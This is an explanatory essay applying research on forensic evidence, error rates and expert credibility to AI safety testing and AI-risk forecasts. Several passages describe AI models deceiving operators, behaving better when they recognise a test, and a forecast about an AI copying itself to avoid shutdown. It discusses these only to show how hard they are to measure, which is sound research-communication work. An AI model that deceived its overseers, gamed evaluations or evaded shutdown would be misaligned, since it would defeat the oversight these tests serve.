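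The answer scale also affects the results. Percentage scales limit the changes that participants can report, but removing the limit did not reveal larger changes. When Thompson and Newman let participants write any odds, the median effective ratio was only 1.5, and most people wrote numbers of one or two digits. Participants who ticked a box on the scale with tenfold steps changed their estimates much more. They may have chosen a place on the list without thinking much about its number, so it is unclear which method better measures participants' beliefs.

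The size of the undervaluation is therefore uncertain. The difference between DNA and shoeprints is more certain, because it appeared with both methods. The weak-evidence effect for verbal phrases also still holds. Distrust of an expert should move the effective ratio towards 1, where evidence changes nothing. The ratio should fall below 1 only if the listener takes the testimony as a sign of the opposite, as the judge in the stick game may do.

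### Predictions for AI evidence

The experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed used DNA, fingerprints, shoeprints and voice recordings. What they imply about AI is therefore a prediction.

Officials will probably sometimes take weak evidence of danger as reassurance. For example, if an expert calls the log pattern in the deleted-records case "weak support" and gives no number, many jurors may become less inclined to blame the AI agent.

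The stick game suggests that the effect of weak evidence also depends on who presents it. When a group campaigning against AI tells a committee that it has "limited evidence" of a model deceiving users, listeners may assume that this is the best evidence the group could find. They have less reason to assume this about a government laboratory that reports every test it runs. A developer that offers weak evidence of safety could hurt its case for the same reason as the campaign group.

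Officials may also fail to distinguish good tests from mediocre ones. A flag from an AI test has a likelihood ratio above 100 only if the test flags fewer than 1% of harmless models. Many results will therefore probably fall in the range where participants treated ratios of 5 and 55 alike. If a legislator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a flag with a ratio of 5 should raise that probability to 56%, and one with a ratio of 55 should raise it to 93%. A legislator who finds the two flags equally convincing has no reason to ask for the better test.

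It is less clear whether people would treat two AI risks alike if one were a thousand times larger, such as yearly risks of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The experiments varied the strength of evidence about a past event, not the size of a future risk. Presenting both figures side by side seems wise, since most people in the 2018 experiment could rank two very small probabilities shown that way.

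AI testing is a young field, and legislators may put a low ceiling on the weight they give its results, as participants did with shoeprints, or a high one if they assume that anything done by computer is precise. A low ceiling could be reasonable. Kokotajlo gave the senators reasons to doubt that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere, and a senator who accepts them should discount a good score. The ceiling would become a distortion if officials kept discounting a test after its makers had shown that it worked. Researchers could look for such a ceiling by asking participants how far they trust each field, then attributing the same likelihood ratio to a DNA laboratory, a shoeprint examiner or an AI evaluator.

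## Error rates and what a test result can show

In 2011 Adam Scott, of Plymouth in south-west England, was charged with raping a woman in Manchester. A private laboratory had reported that his DNA matched a sample from the victim. Phone records placed him at home, more than 300 kilometres away, but he spent five months in custody before an investigation found that laboratory staff had contaminated the sample with his DNA. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) cite the case in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* as an example of human error, which they consider far more likely than a coincidental match. A random match probability, however small, does not include the chance of this kind of mistake.

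### The larger error sets the limit

Koehler argued in 1996 that the jury's evidence is only a laboratory's report of a match, which may be wrong. An innocent person can be reported as a match because of a coincidence or because of a laboratory error. If p is the random match probability and e is the laboratory's false-positive rate, the chance of one or the other is

e + (1 − e) × p

With the figures from the earlier example, 1 in a million for p and 1 in 1,000 for e, this comes to about 0.001001. The likelihood ratio is then 999 if the laboratory never misses a true match. Testing more of the DNA, so that only 1 person in a billion would match, raises the ratio only to 1,000. Halving the laboratory's error rate roughly doubles the ratio.

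An expert who gives only the "1 in a million" figure therefore overstates the evidence about a thousandfold. The difference matters most when there is little other evidence. If the probability that the suspect left the trace was 1 in 10,000 before the DNA test, a likelihood ratio of a million raises it to 99%, but a ratio of 999 raises it only to about 9%.

Koehler took error rates from proficiency tests, in which laboratories compare samples whose true sources the organisers know. Five sets of results from 1988 to 1994 gave likelihood ratios between several hundred and several thousand, at a time when experts were giving juries figures in the millions and trillions. Laboratories may make fewer mistakes now, but their error rates still limit the likelihood ratio.

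Other errors matter when the question is broader than whose blood was found. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence alleged that the police had planted some of the blood. If a juror thought there was a 20% chance of this, the blood could have a likelihood ratio of at most 5 on whether Simpson had been at the scene, however reliable the laboratory was. Koehler wanted DNA experts to testify only about whose blood it was, because they have no expertise in police misconduct. Similarly, an expert on computer logs may be able to show that an AI agent deleted a company's records but have no expertise in judging whether the agent's developer was careless.

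### Objections to using an average error rate

Bruce Weir, the prosecution's statistician in the Simpson case, testified, "I reject the notion of error rates in case work." This is a serious position, because the jury wants to know whether this laboratory made a mistake in this case, and jurors can't learn that from an average error rate over many laboratories. In a 1996 report, the US National Research Council accepted this argument and advised against combining error rates with match probabilities.

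Koehler replied that laboratories can't all be better than average, though each can give reasons to think it is, such as experienced analysts or double-checking, just as every newly married couple can give reasons why they won't divorce. A laboratory that wants the jury to use a lower rate should have test results to support it, and few had them. Ten correct answers out of ten are still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and a hundred out of a hundred with one of up to 3%.

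I find that reply convincing where the average is the best information available, but a case may offer something better.

If two laboratories test a sample independently and get the same result, an analyst's mistake is unlikely to explain it. Both results will still be wrong if someone mislabelled the sample before either laboratory received it.

### What jurors do with a laboratory error rate

In 1995 Koehler and two colleagues gave mock jurors a random match probability of 1 in a billion and a laboratory error rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, presenting the error rate along with the match probability did not change the verdicts. Kaye and colleagues report, from a different comparison in the same work, that participants who received only the match probability convicted twice as often as those who received more informative figures, such as a single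 rate combining both kinds of error. Both accounts could be true if jurors ignored the error rate when they also saw the more impressive match probability, but used a combined figure when they were given one.

Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, also found that people combine the two figures incorrectly. Their 219 students read about a sexual assault case. In one version the chance of a coincidental match was 2% and the chance of a laboratory error was 1 in a billion, and in another the figures were swapped. The combined chance is about 2% in both versions, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. Participants gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires, and how much weight they gave it depended partly on their existing beliefs about laboratory mistakes and tampering.

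Those beliefs may explain an odd result from Nance and Morris. Some members of their Illinois jury pool learned that the laboratory's false-positive rate was 1 in 1,000, about 40 times the chance of a coincidental match. This should have made them less willing to convict, but when it had any detectable effect, it made them more willing. A juror who had assumed that laboratories get 1 test in 50 wrong would find 1 in 1,000 reassuring, because it raises the likelihood ratio from about 50 to nearly 1,000.

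In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, Reiser (2015) gave 204 people a case about a theft from an office safe. Telling some of them about false positives made no detectable difference.

Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) report the most encouraging results in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* They tested undergraduates and then members of a county jury pool. When the chance of a false report of a match was higher, participants thought guilt less likely and convicted less often. On average, their judgments were close to what Bayes' rule requires, but they gave the DNA evidence too much weight when false reports were more likely than coincidental matches. According to Thompson and Newman, the jury pool participants were given a random match probability of 1 in a trillion, so almost all the uncertainty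 came from possible laboratory error.

Earlier researchers may have found only undervaluation partly because their percentage scales left participants little room to exceed the correct answer.

Telling jurors about error rates can also change how they weigh one kind of evidence and not another. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) had 897 people read about a convenience store robbery in which either a fingerprint or a voice recording linked the defendant to the crime. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint as with the voice recording. Instructions about error rates reduced guilty votes only when an examiner said outright that the fingerprint was the defendant's, and not when the examiner gave a likelihood ratio or the evidence was a voice recording. Participants probably already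 doubted the voice comparison, while many may have assumed that fingerprint identifications are never wrong.

If the same holds for AI, an error rate will change the most minds when officials think the test is infallible. A committee that already distrusts AI testing might find a published error rate reassuring, as Nance and Morris's jurors seem to have.

### Showing how examiners performed

An expert can describe how often examiners get such comparisons right, which Ribeiro and colleagues call diagnostic information, instead of giving a likelihood ratio. Thompson (2018) expects juries to find hit rates and false-positive rates easier to follow than the statistics used to check likelihood ratios.

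In Ribeiro and colleagues' first experiment, 738 people read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some received a likelihood ratio between 5 and 550,000. Others read that examiners had judged 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints, and had been right between 50% and 99% of the time. Participants' estimates of the chance that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the likelihood ratio. Their estimates of guilt rose with accuracy but did not detectably change with the ratio.

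The choice of numbers explains some of this. Examiners who are right 50% of the time are guessing, so their "match" has a likelihood ratio of 1. At 99% accuracy, the ratio is 99. Someone who started at even odds and followed Bayes' rule would move from 50% to 99% across the accuracy levels, but only from 83% to nearly 100% across the likelihood ratios, and so would have seemed more sensitive to accuracy too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of levels are not equivalent.

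Their second experiment, with 499 people, is harder to explain away:

| Information about the fingerprint | Average estimate that it was the defendant's |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 5.5 million | 84% |
| The same ratio, and examiners who are right 63% of the time | 66% |
| Only the 63% accuracy | 63% |
| The same ratio, and examiners who are right 99% of the time | 90% |

The participants who learned of the 63% accuracy were right to disregard the 5.5 million almost entirely. If examiners declare a match for 63% of matching pairs and 37% of non-matching pairs, a declared match has a likelihood ratio of only 63 ÷ 37, or 1.7. Someone who starts at even odds should therefore put the probability of a true match at 63%. But some participants may have just repeated the 63% they had read, which is the wrong answer for anyone who starts at different odds. If the probability based on the other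 evidence had been 1%, the correct answer would have been 1.7%.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that error rates mattered more in their experiment than in the 1995 study because they explained to participants where the rates came from. The 1995 participants read only one sentence about the chance of human error. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the 1995 study used a random match probability instead of a likelihood ratio, and that people may treat the two differently.

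The size of the error rate probably matters as well. Examiners who are wrong 37% of the time are nearly useless, but DNA evidence with an error rate of 1 in 50 is still strong. A juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 20% should move to about 93% with that rate and to over 99% with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and might reasonably convict in both cases. Unchanged verdicts therefore do not show that the 1995 jurors ignored the error rate. To find out, researchers would have to vary the size of the rate and the explanation separately.

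### No failures in 300 trials

AI testers also report counts, and the count that sounds best is zero. Suppose a tester gives an AI model 300 tasks in which it could deceive its operator, and sees no deception. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

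A model that deceives its operator in 1% of tasks would pass all 300 tasks in about one of every 20 runs of the test. Koehler's limits of 26% and 3% come from the same formula. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

When testers report a 95% upper bound of 1% after a clean result, they mean that a model with a true error rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of producing that result. A legislator could easily take the bound to mean a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, but that chance also depends on the other evidence about the model.

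The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester, or the software that grades the answers, catches only 60% of them, a clean result is compatible with a rate of 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. The limits for other cases are:

| Trials with no failure seen | All failures caught | 60% caught | 10% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
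| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1.0% |

A tester who catches one failure in ten needs 3,000 trials to learn as much as a perfect tester learns from 300.

Repeating tasks can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the model always responds the same way to the same task, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

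Even an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring for a widely used system. At that rate, 2 billion similar tasks a year would produce 20 million failures. A tester would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in a million.

### Why a test may miss a failure altogether

More trials help only if the test resembles the conditions that matter. A model may fail a hacking task because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded instruction. A more patient criminal might get it to succeed. Testers can reduce this problem by trying hard to bring out the model's full ability, but someone else may still find a better method.

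The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The 20% figure applies to someone who gets one attempt, and the 89% figure to an attacker who can make ten.

Testing what a model would choose to do raises different problems. The behaviour may appear only in long conversations, or only when the model has access to real money or passwords. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, as Kokotajlo warned the senators. Reiser notes that forensic laboratories also work more carefully when they know they are being tested. For this reason, Koehler preferred blind tests, in which analysts think they are handling an ordinary case. Blind tests are difficult to run on an AI model that is good at spotting artificial situations.

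If a model always recognises a particular test, and never misbehaves when it recognises one, 3 million trials without misbehaviour provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. As with DNA evidence, the larger source of error limits what the result can show, and reducing the smaller one helps very little.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how such doubts add up. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. The paper's example is the claim that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", partly because the system would not help attackers "in any realistic setting". Testers can try only some settings, so the claim also depends on assumptions about the rest.

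Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of this argument, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993^7 is roughly 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, they would be only 70% confident in all seven. They assumed that the components were independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim could justify higher overall confidence. A legislator who hears only that a system is safe cannot tell whether the developer is 70% or 95% confident.

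### Scores, passes and "no evidence"

A benchmark score of 90% means that a model got 90% of a particular set of tasks right. Real tasks may be much harder or easier than those in the benchmark, so the score doesn't show that the model will succeed in 90% of real cyberattacks or get one in ten of a lawyer's questions wrong, though a listener might conclude either. Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. On 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so another model's score of 92% is weak evidence that the other model is better.

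A model passes a test when its result meets a threshold that someone chose. A legislator who hears that a model passed needs to know the threshold and how many dangerous models would also pass. In the earlier example of a test for hidden misbehaviour, a pass was reassuring when the test caught 90% of deceptive models and nearly worthless when it caught 30%.

"We found no evidence of deception" is even less informative, because it omits the number of trials. A tester who saw no deception in ten trials could write it, and so could one who saw none in 3,000. The first tester cannot exclude a failure rate of 26%, while the second can exclude anything much above 0.1%. The first could equally write "we could not rule out frequent deception", which would probably alarm a lay reader who would have found the original wording comforting.

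Some 2026 assessments of AI state these uncertainties, but often in words rather than numbers. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a warning about false negatives. A reader cannot include that warning in the formula for a clean result without an estimate of how many problems the methods would miss. The missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey raises a more basic problem. If 1 of 20 employees reports a problem and 3 do not answer, the share with a problem could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, but counting the missing answers as "no" gives exactly 5%.

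Hobbhahn's figures for how much Claude speeds up code do not show whether the latest one, 52 times, was a typical result or the best of many attempts. The increase is so large that the answer may not change the overall picture, but it would matter to anyone using the figure to predict Claude's typical performance.

### What must accompany an error rate

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms. Ribeiro and colleagues report a trial of a home pregnancy test on 240 women, half of them pregnant. The test was right for 216 of them, or 90%. But it missed 22 of the 120 pregnancies (18%) and gave a false positive to only 2 of the other 120 women (under 2%). A positive result was therefore much more trustworthy than a negative one.

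In a fingerprint study, examiners missed 35 of 444 matching pairs and wrongly declared a match for 3 of 444 non-matching pairs. These figures give a declared match a likelihood ratio of about 136. But three errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, which would reduce the ratio to about 50.

For an AI test, a tester can measure both kinds of error by mixing conversations that contain known deception with honest ones and counting what the test flags. With invented numbers, a usable statement would contain the following:

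| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | The test missed 40 of 100 deceptive conversations |
| False alarms | It flagged 8 of 400 honest ones |
| Sample | Staff wrote the deceptive conversations, covering 25 kinds of task |
| Test conditions | The model had no internet access and one attempt at each task |
| Likeness to real use | Customers will give the model internet access and let it work for days |

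A company could truthfully call this test "90% accurate", because the test classified 452 of the 500 conversations correctly. But it missed 40% of the deceptive conversations, and that figure matters most to a regulator deciding how much to trust a result that finds no deception.

The last row is harder to reduce to a percentage than the first two. Staff may have written deceptions that are easier to spot than a model's own, and nobody can count the real ones that go unnoticed. The tester can still say which differences from real use are likely to make the test miss more failures. Here, the missing internet access and the short tasks probably both do, so a regulator should treat the 40% as a minimum.

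## How an expert's confidence is heard

Most legislators and jurors will not recalculate a likelihood ratio from a table of error rates, but they will notice whether the expert presenting the table seems sure of it. Judging accuracy by confidence is reasonable when the two usually go together. If an examiner of computer logs is right 90% of the time when certain and 60% when hesitant, a juror who knows nothing about logs can learn a good deal by listening for hesitation.

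Experts are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. Listeners have less reason to assume that a speaker is well calibrated when the speaker gains from appearing sure. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes an "arms race" in which politicians try to show more confidence than their rivals. Expert witnesses may face similar pressure, because lawyers choose whom to call and reportedly prefer experts who reach definite conclusions.

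Confidence can also grow without new evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an eyewitness might hesitantly pick out a suspect, then hear from a police officer that the choice was clearly right. The eyewitness would sound surer the next time, and the jury would see only the later confidence. Praise and repetition might also raise the confidence of an AI researcher who has given the same warning at a dozen hearings. A committee could ask when the researcher formed the view and what evidence has appeared since.

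### Confident witnesses in mock trials

Psychologists at the University of Alabama filmed two actors playing an expert witness at the sentencing of a murderer. The expert testified that the murderer was likely to be violent again. The jury could not check this forecast, just as an audience cannot check a forecast about AI risk. In one version, the expert spoke in a shaky voice and left sentences unfinished. In another, the expert spoke steadily and was "reasonably certain". In a third, the expert leaned forward, spoke loudly and fast, and was "certain".

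The 299 students who watched found the steady expert the most credible, the emphatic one slightly less so and the nervous one much less so. They rated the steady and emphatic experts as about equally confident, so the emphatic expert probably lost credibility for some other reason, such as seeming pushy or unwilling to admit doubt. The psychologists changed voice, posture and wording together, so it is unclear which of these mattered. But the results show that an expert can admit some doubt and still be believed, at least if the delivery is calm.

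Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that an error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a transcript whose key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. The sure witness was more credible until the transcript showed that the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left a room. After that, the uncertain witness was more credible.

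Only about a dozen students read each version in the first experiment, but the second, with 103 participants, gave the same result. In the second, two witnesses contradicted each other about a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

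### When checking is hard

In those experiments, participants learned of the error without having to look for it. A legislator usually has to spend time finding out whether an expert has been right before. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much having to check matters by asking people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders.

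Participants spread their guesses over 14 ten-pound bands. They then heard from a fictional adviser who, they were told, had seen a full-length photograph. The adviser named one band, with either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and was either always right or always wrong. Participants could then revise their guesses, and accurate guesses earned them tickets in a prize draw.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated confident advisers who had been wrong as the least credible. The advisers' accuracy also affected how closely people followed their advice, but their confidence had no detectable effect on this.

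In the second study, 377 people either learned for free whether the adviser had been right, never learned it, or could pay one ticket per photograph to find out. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their own estimate towards the adviser's:

| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

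The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Without information about accuracy, however, participants followed confident advisers much further, and whether the adviser was right made no difference. This was reasonable given what they knew, because an adviser's claim to be 95% confident is evidence when nothing suggests otherwise.

More worryingly, when participants could buy information, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid to check, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Yet a confident adviser who is wrong does the most harm, because people follow the advice further. If committee members behave similarly, they will ask their staff to look into hesitant witnesses more often than confident ones. A clerk could counter this by attaching each expert's past forecasts to the briefing papers, so that nobody has to request them.

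How an expert conveys confidence also matters. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task, guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read what each candidate had said about their own performance in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, the confident one sprawling and speaking boldly, the cautious one hunched and quiet.

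In a study by Tenney and colleagues, participants chose between two candidates, one of whom showed confidence through either a written boast or a bold manner. More than two-thirds chose the confident candidate in both conditions. After participants learned that both candidates had scored below average, support for the confident one fell to 40% among those who had read the boast but stayed at 67% among those who had seen only the bold manner. The researchers explain that posture and tone commit a person to nothing specific, so a bad result does not clearly contradict them.

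A witness who tells a committee "I am 90% sure that this system cannot do that" takes a risk that a witness who only sounds confident avoids. Asking every expert for a number makes it easier to compare their confidence with what happens later.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Experts may fear that admitting uncertainty will make their audience trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also read a range (a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000). Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

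Average trust in the figure was 4.5 out of 7 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the vague sentence but not with the range. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four of their experiments, ranges reduced trust in the numbers a little, and vague caveats reduced it more than three times as much. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate with or without a range. The range made the rate seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

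A reader who learns that a figure is uncertain should trust it somewhat less. That reaction becomes a distortion if readers misjudge how uncertain the figure is, and there is some sign that they do. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. A legislator might likewise react the same way to "5–20%" and "1–60%", although the second range is far less informative about the risk.

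Later research mostly agrees that ranges do not damage trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports this result for 10,519 people in 12 countries who read a covid-19 statistic. Kerr and colleagues also tested a forecast, which is closer to the AI case. British participants read that the country should expect about 591 covid deaths a day in the coming week, and some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not detectably reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters. However, an American study they cite found that people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future deaths.

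*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. But an average near zero can hide opposite reactions. In two experiments on vaccines and extreme weather, people's reaction to a statement of uncertainty depended on how well the evidence fitted what they already believed. Worried and sceptical senators might likewise react in opposite ways to a caveat about AI risk.

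The kind of uncertainty an expert expresses also affects credibility. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among scientists slightly lowered it. AI forecasters disagree widely, so the loss of credibility may apply to them more than the gain.

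The *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, concludes from the 2020 experiments that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." This is a fair summary for official statistics, where the range comes from data, but a range around an AI forecast usually comes from someone's judgement. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* points out that researchers know little about how people react when experts disclose that kind of uncertainty. A range still seems better than "this is very uncertain", which did more damage in the experiments and gives a legislator less to work with.

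### Cross-examination, opposing experts and proficiency records

Courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak testimony. Ideally, these lead jurors to give flawed testimony less weight without discounting sound testimony. They might instead make jurors more sceptical of all testimony. Researchers can tell which happens only by testing both sound and flawed testimony.

In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested how an opposing expert affects jurors. Mock jurors read an account of a trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. When an opposing expert testified for the prosecution, jurors became more sceptical of the defence's expert and convicted more often. This happened whether or not the research was flawed, even when the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the method.

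Cross-examination can work better when it concentrates on one defect. In 2015 Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that such questioning helped mock jurors notice that an expert's study had no control group, a comparison group that doesn't get the treatment. A pointed question may be easier to follow than a rival expert's critique, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Knowing an expert's record has also made mock jurors more discerning. In 2020 William Crozier, Jeff Kukucka and Brandon Garrett told some mock jurors how a forensic examiner had scored on proficiency tests. A low score reduced convictions, but a high score led to no more convictions than giving no score, presumably because people already assume that examiners are good. Cross-examination reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a low score. Similarly, in the fingerprint experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues,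 giving participants a figure for examiners' accuracy changed their estimates.

People who recognise stronger evidence may not give it more weight when judging guilt. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, participants with doctorates had much more confidence in a finding from a large sample than in one from a small sample (70 against 43, on average), but sample size made no detectable difference to their judgements of guilt.

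A legislative hearing that sets an AI company's expert against a critic may leave members doubting both. Members might learn more by asking each of them a specific question, such as "How many failures would your test have missed?"

### Forecasters nobody can score in time

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to help legislators, so they are in the same position as study participants who never learned whether their adviser was right and followed the confident one.

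Shorter-term forecasts can partly fill the gap. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028, and people can check then whether they have. Suppose another expert says 10%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome five times the probability that the other expert did (50 ÷ 10). If it doesn't, the other expert will have given the outcome 1.8 times the probability that Kokotajlo did (90 ÷ 50). Either result should shift a senator's opinion of the two forecasters, but neither would show that one of them had been foolish.

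If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, many listeners will call the forecast wrong, although one in ten such events should happen. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had used words when an improbable event happened, but less when it did not.

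Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament now have a track record, because in 2025 the institute scored their answers to questions that had come due. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Experts had given this an average probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress on this question, but the experts were closer. Experts also did better on the other AI benchmarks that the institute scored.

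This is a reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves, but not enough reason to prefer their 3% for extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.38%. An extinction forecast also depends on whether people lose control of capable systems and whether that would kill everyone, and the tournament has not tested anyone's judgement on either question. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the early questions and how worried they were about long-run risks.

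The amount of evidence is also smaller than the number of questions suggests, because someone who underestimates AI progress will probably miss on several benchmarks for the same reason. Very low probabilities take especially long to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That outcome has a 37% chance if the forecaster is right, and a 5% chance if the true probability of each event is 3%.

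A track record is also unreliable if the forecaster chose what to include. Someone who made 100 predictions can present only the best ten, so a committee should ask for all of them, with their dates and original wording.

An expert's stated reasons can support the parts of a forecast that no track record covers. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two experiments with conflicting witnesses that credibility depends on whether people had good reason for their beliefs. A witness who confidently identifies a man in a car, and later learns that it was the man's identical twin, was wrong but had good reason to be confident. Listeners can judge this only if they know the witness's reasons as well as how certain the witness was.

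When an expert explains an estimate, a vivid, detailed story of how AI causes a disaster may sound more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Legislators can guard against this by asking what observation would lower the estimate. For example, researchers can measure how often AI systems recognise that they are being tested, so a senator could ask Kokotajlo how much his forecasts would change if that rate fell.

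## Estimates based on judgement, and experts who disagree

Extinction forecasts have no track record, so a legislator might settle for one on which well-informed people agree. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for such agreement among 22 people who were worried or sceptical about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median sceptic initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median member of the "concerned" group put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

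FRI chose these people because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common. The 250-fold gap therefore does not measure how much experts in general disagree. In FRI's 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, a co-author of the later study, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters at about 2%, a sixfold difference.

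The study shows that a large disagreement can persist after careful argument. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% and 88%), but they differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

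Events before 2030 seem unlikely to settle this disagreement. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Based on their own answers, learning the result would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer figures come from a different panel and concern a broader event, so they do not show whether the two camps have moved closer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore disagree about the risk simply because they expect different rates of progress. Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on smaller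 disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave a 70% chance.

### Three ways to combine two forecasts

A clerk who wants one number for a briefing paper could average the starting figures, 0.1% and 25%, and write "about 12.6%". Another clerk might average the logarithms of the odds, a common method for small probabilities. It amounts to multiplying the odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 3) and taking the square root:

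√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183, or a probability of about 1.8%.

The plain average makes sense if one of the two groups is right and nobody has any idea which. It mostly reflects the more worried group's estimate and hardly depends on how low the sceptics' estimate is. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the plain average would still be 12.5%. The log-odds average would fall to about 0.002%, because one extremely low estimate can pull it almost to zero.

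A third clerk might multiply the odds without taking the root, as Bayes' rule allows for independent evidence, and get 0.03%, which is lower than either group's figure. That would be correct if both groups had started at 50% and then studied entirely separate evidence, but they had read and argued about much of the same material.

Taking the median of all 22 forecasts doesn't avoid the problem either, because the result can depend on who chooses the participants. If every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant, adding one concerned participant would move the median to the lowest forecast in the concerned group, and adding one sceptic would move it to the highest forecast among the sceptics.

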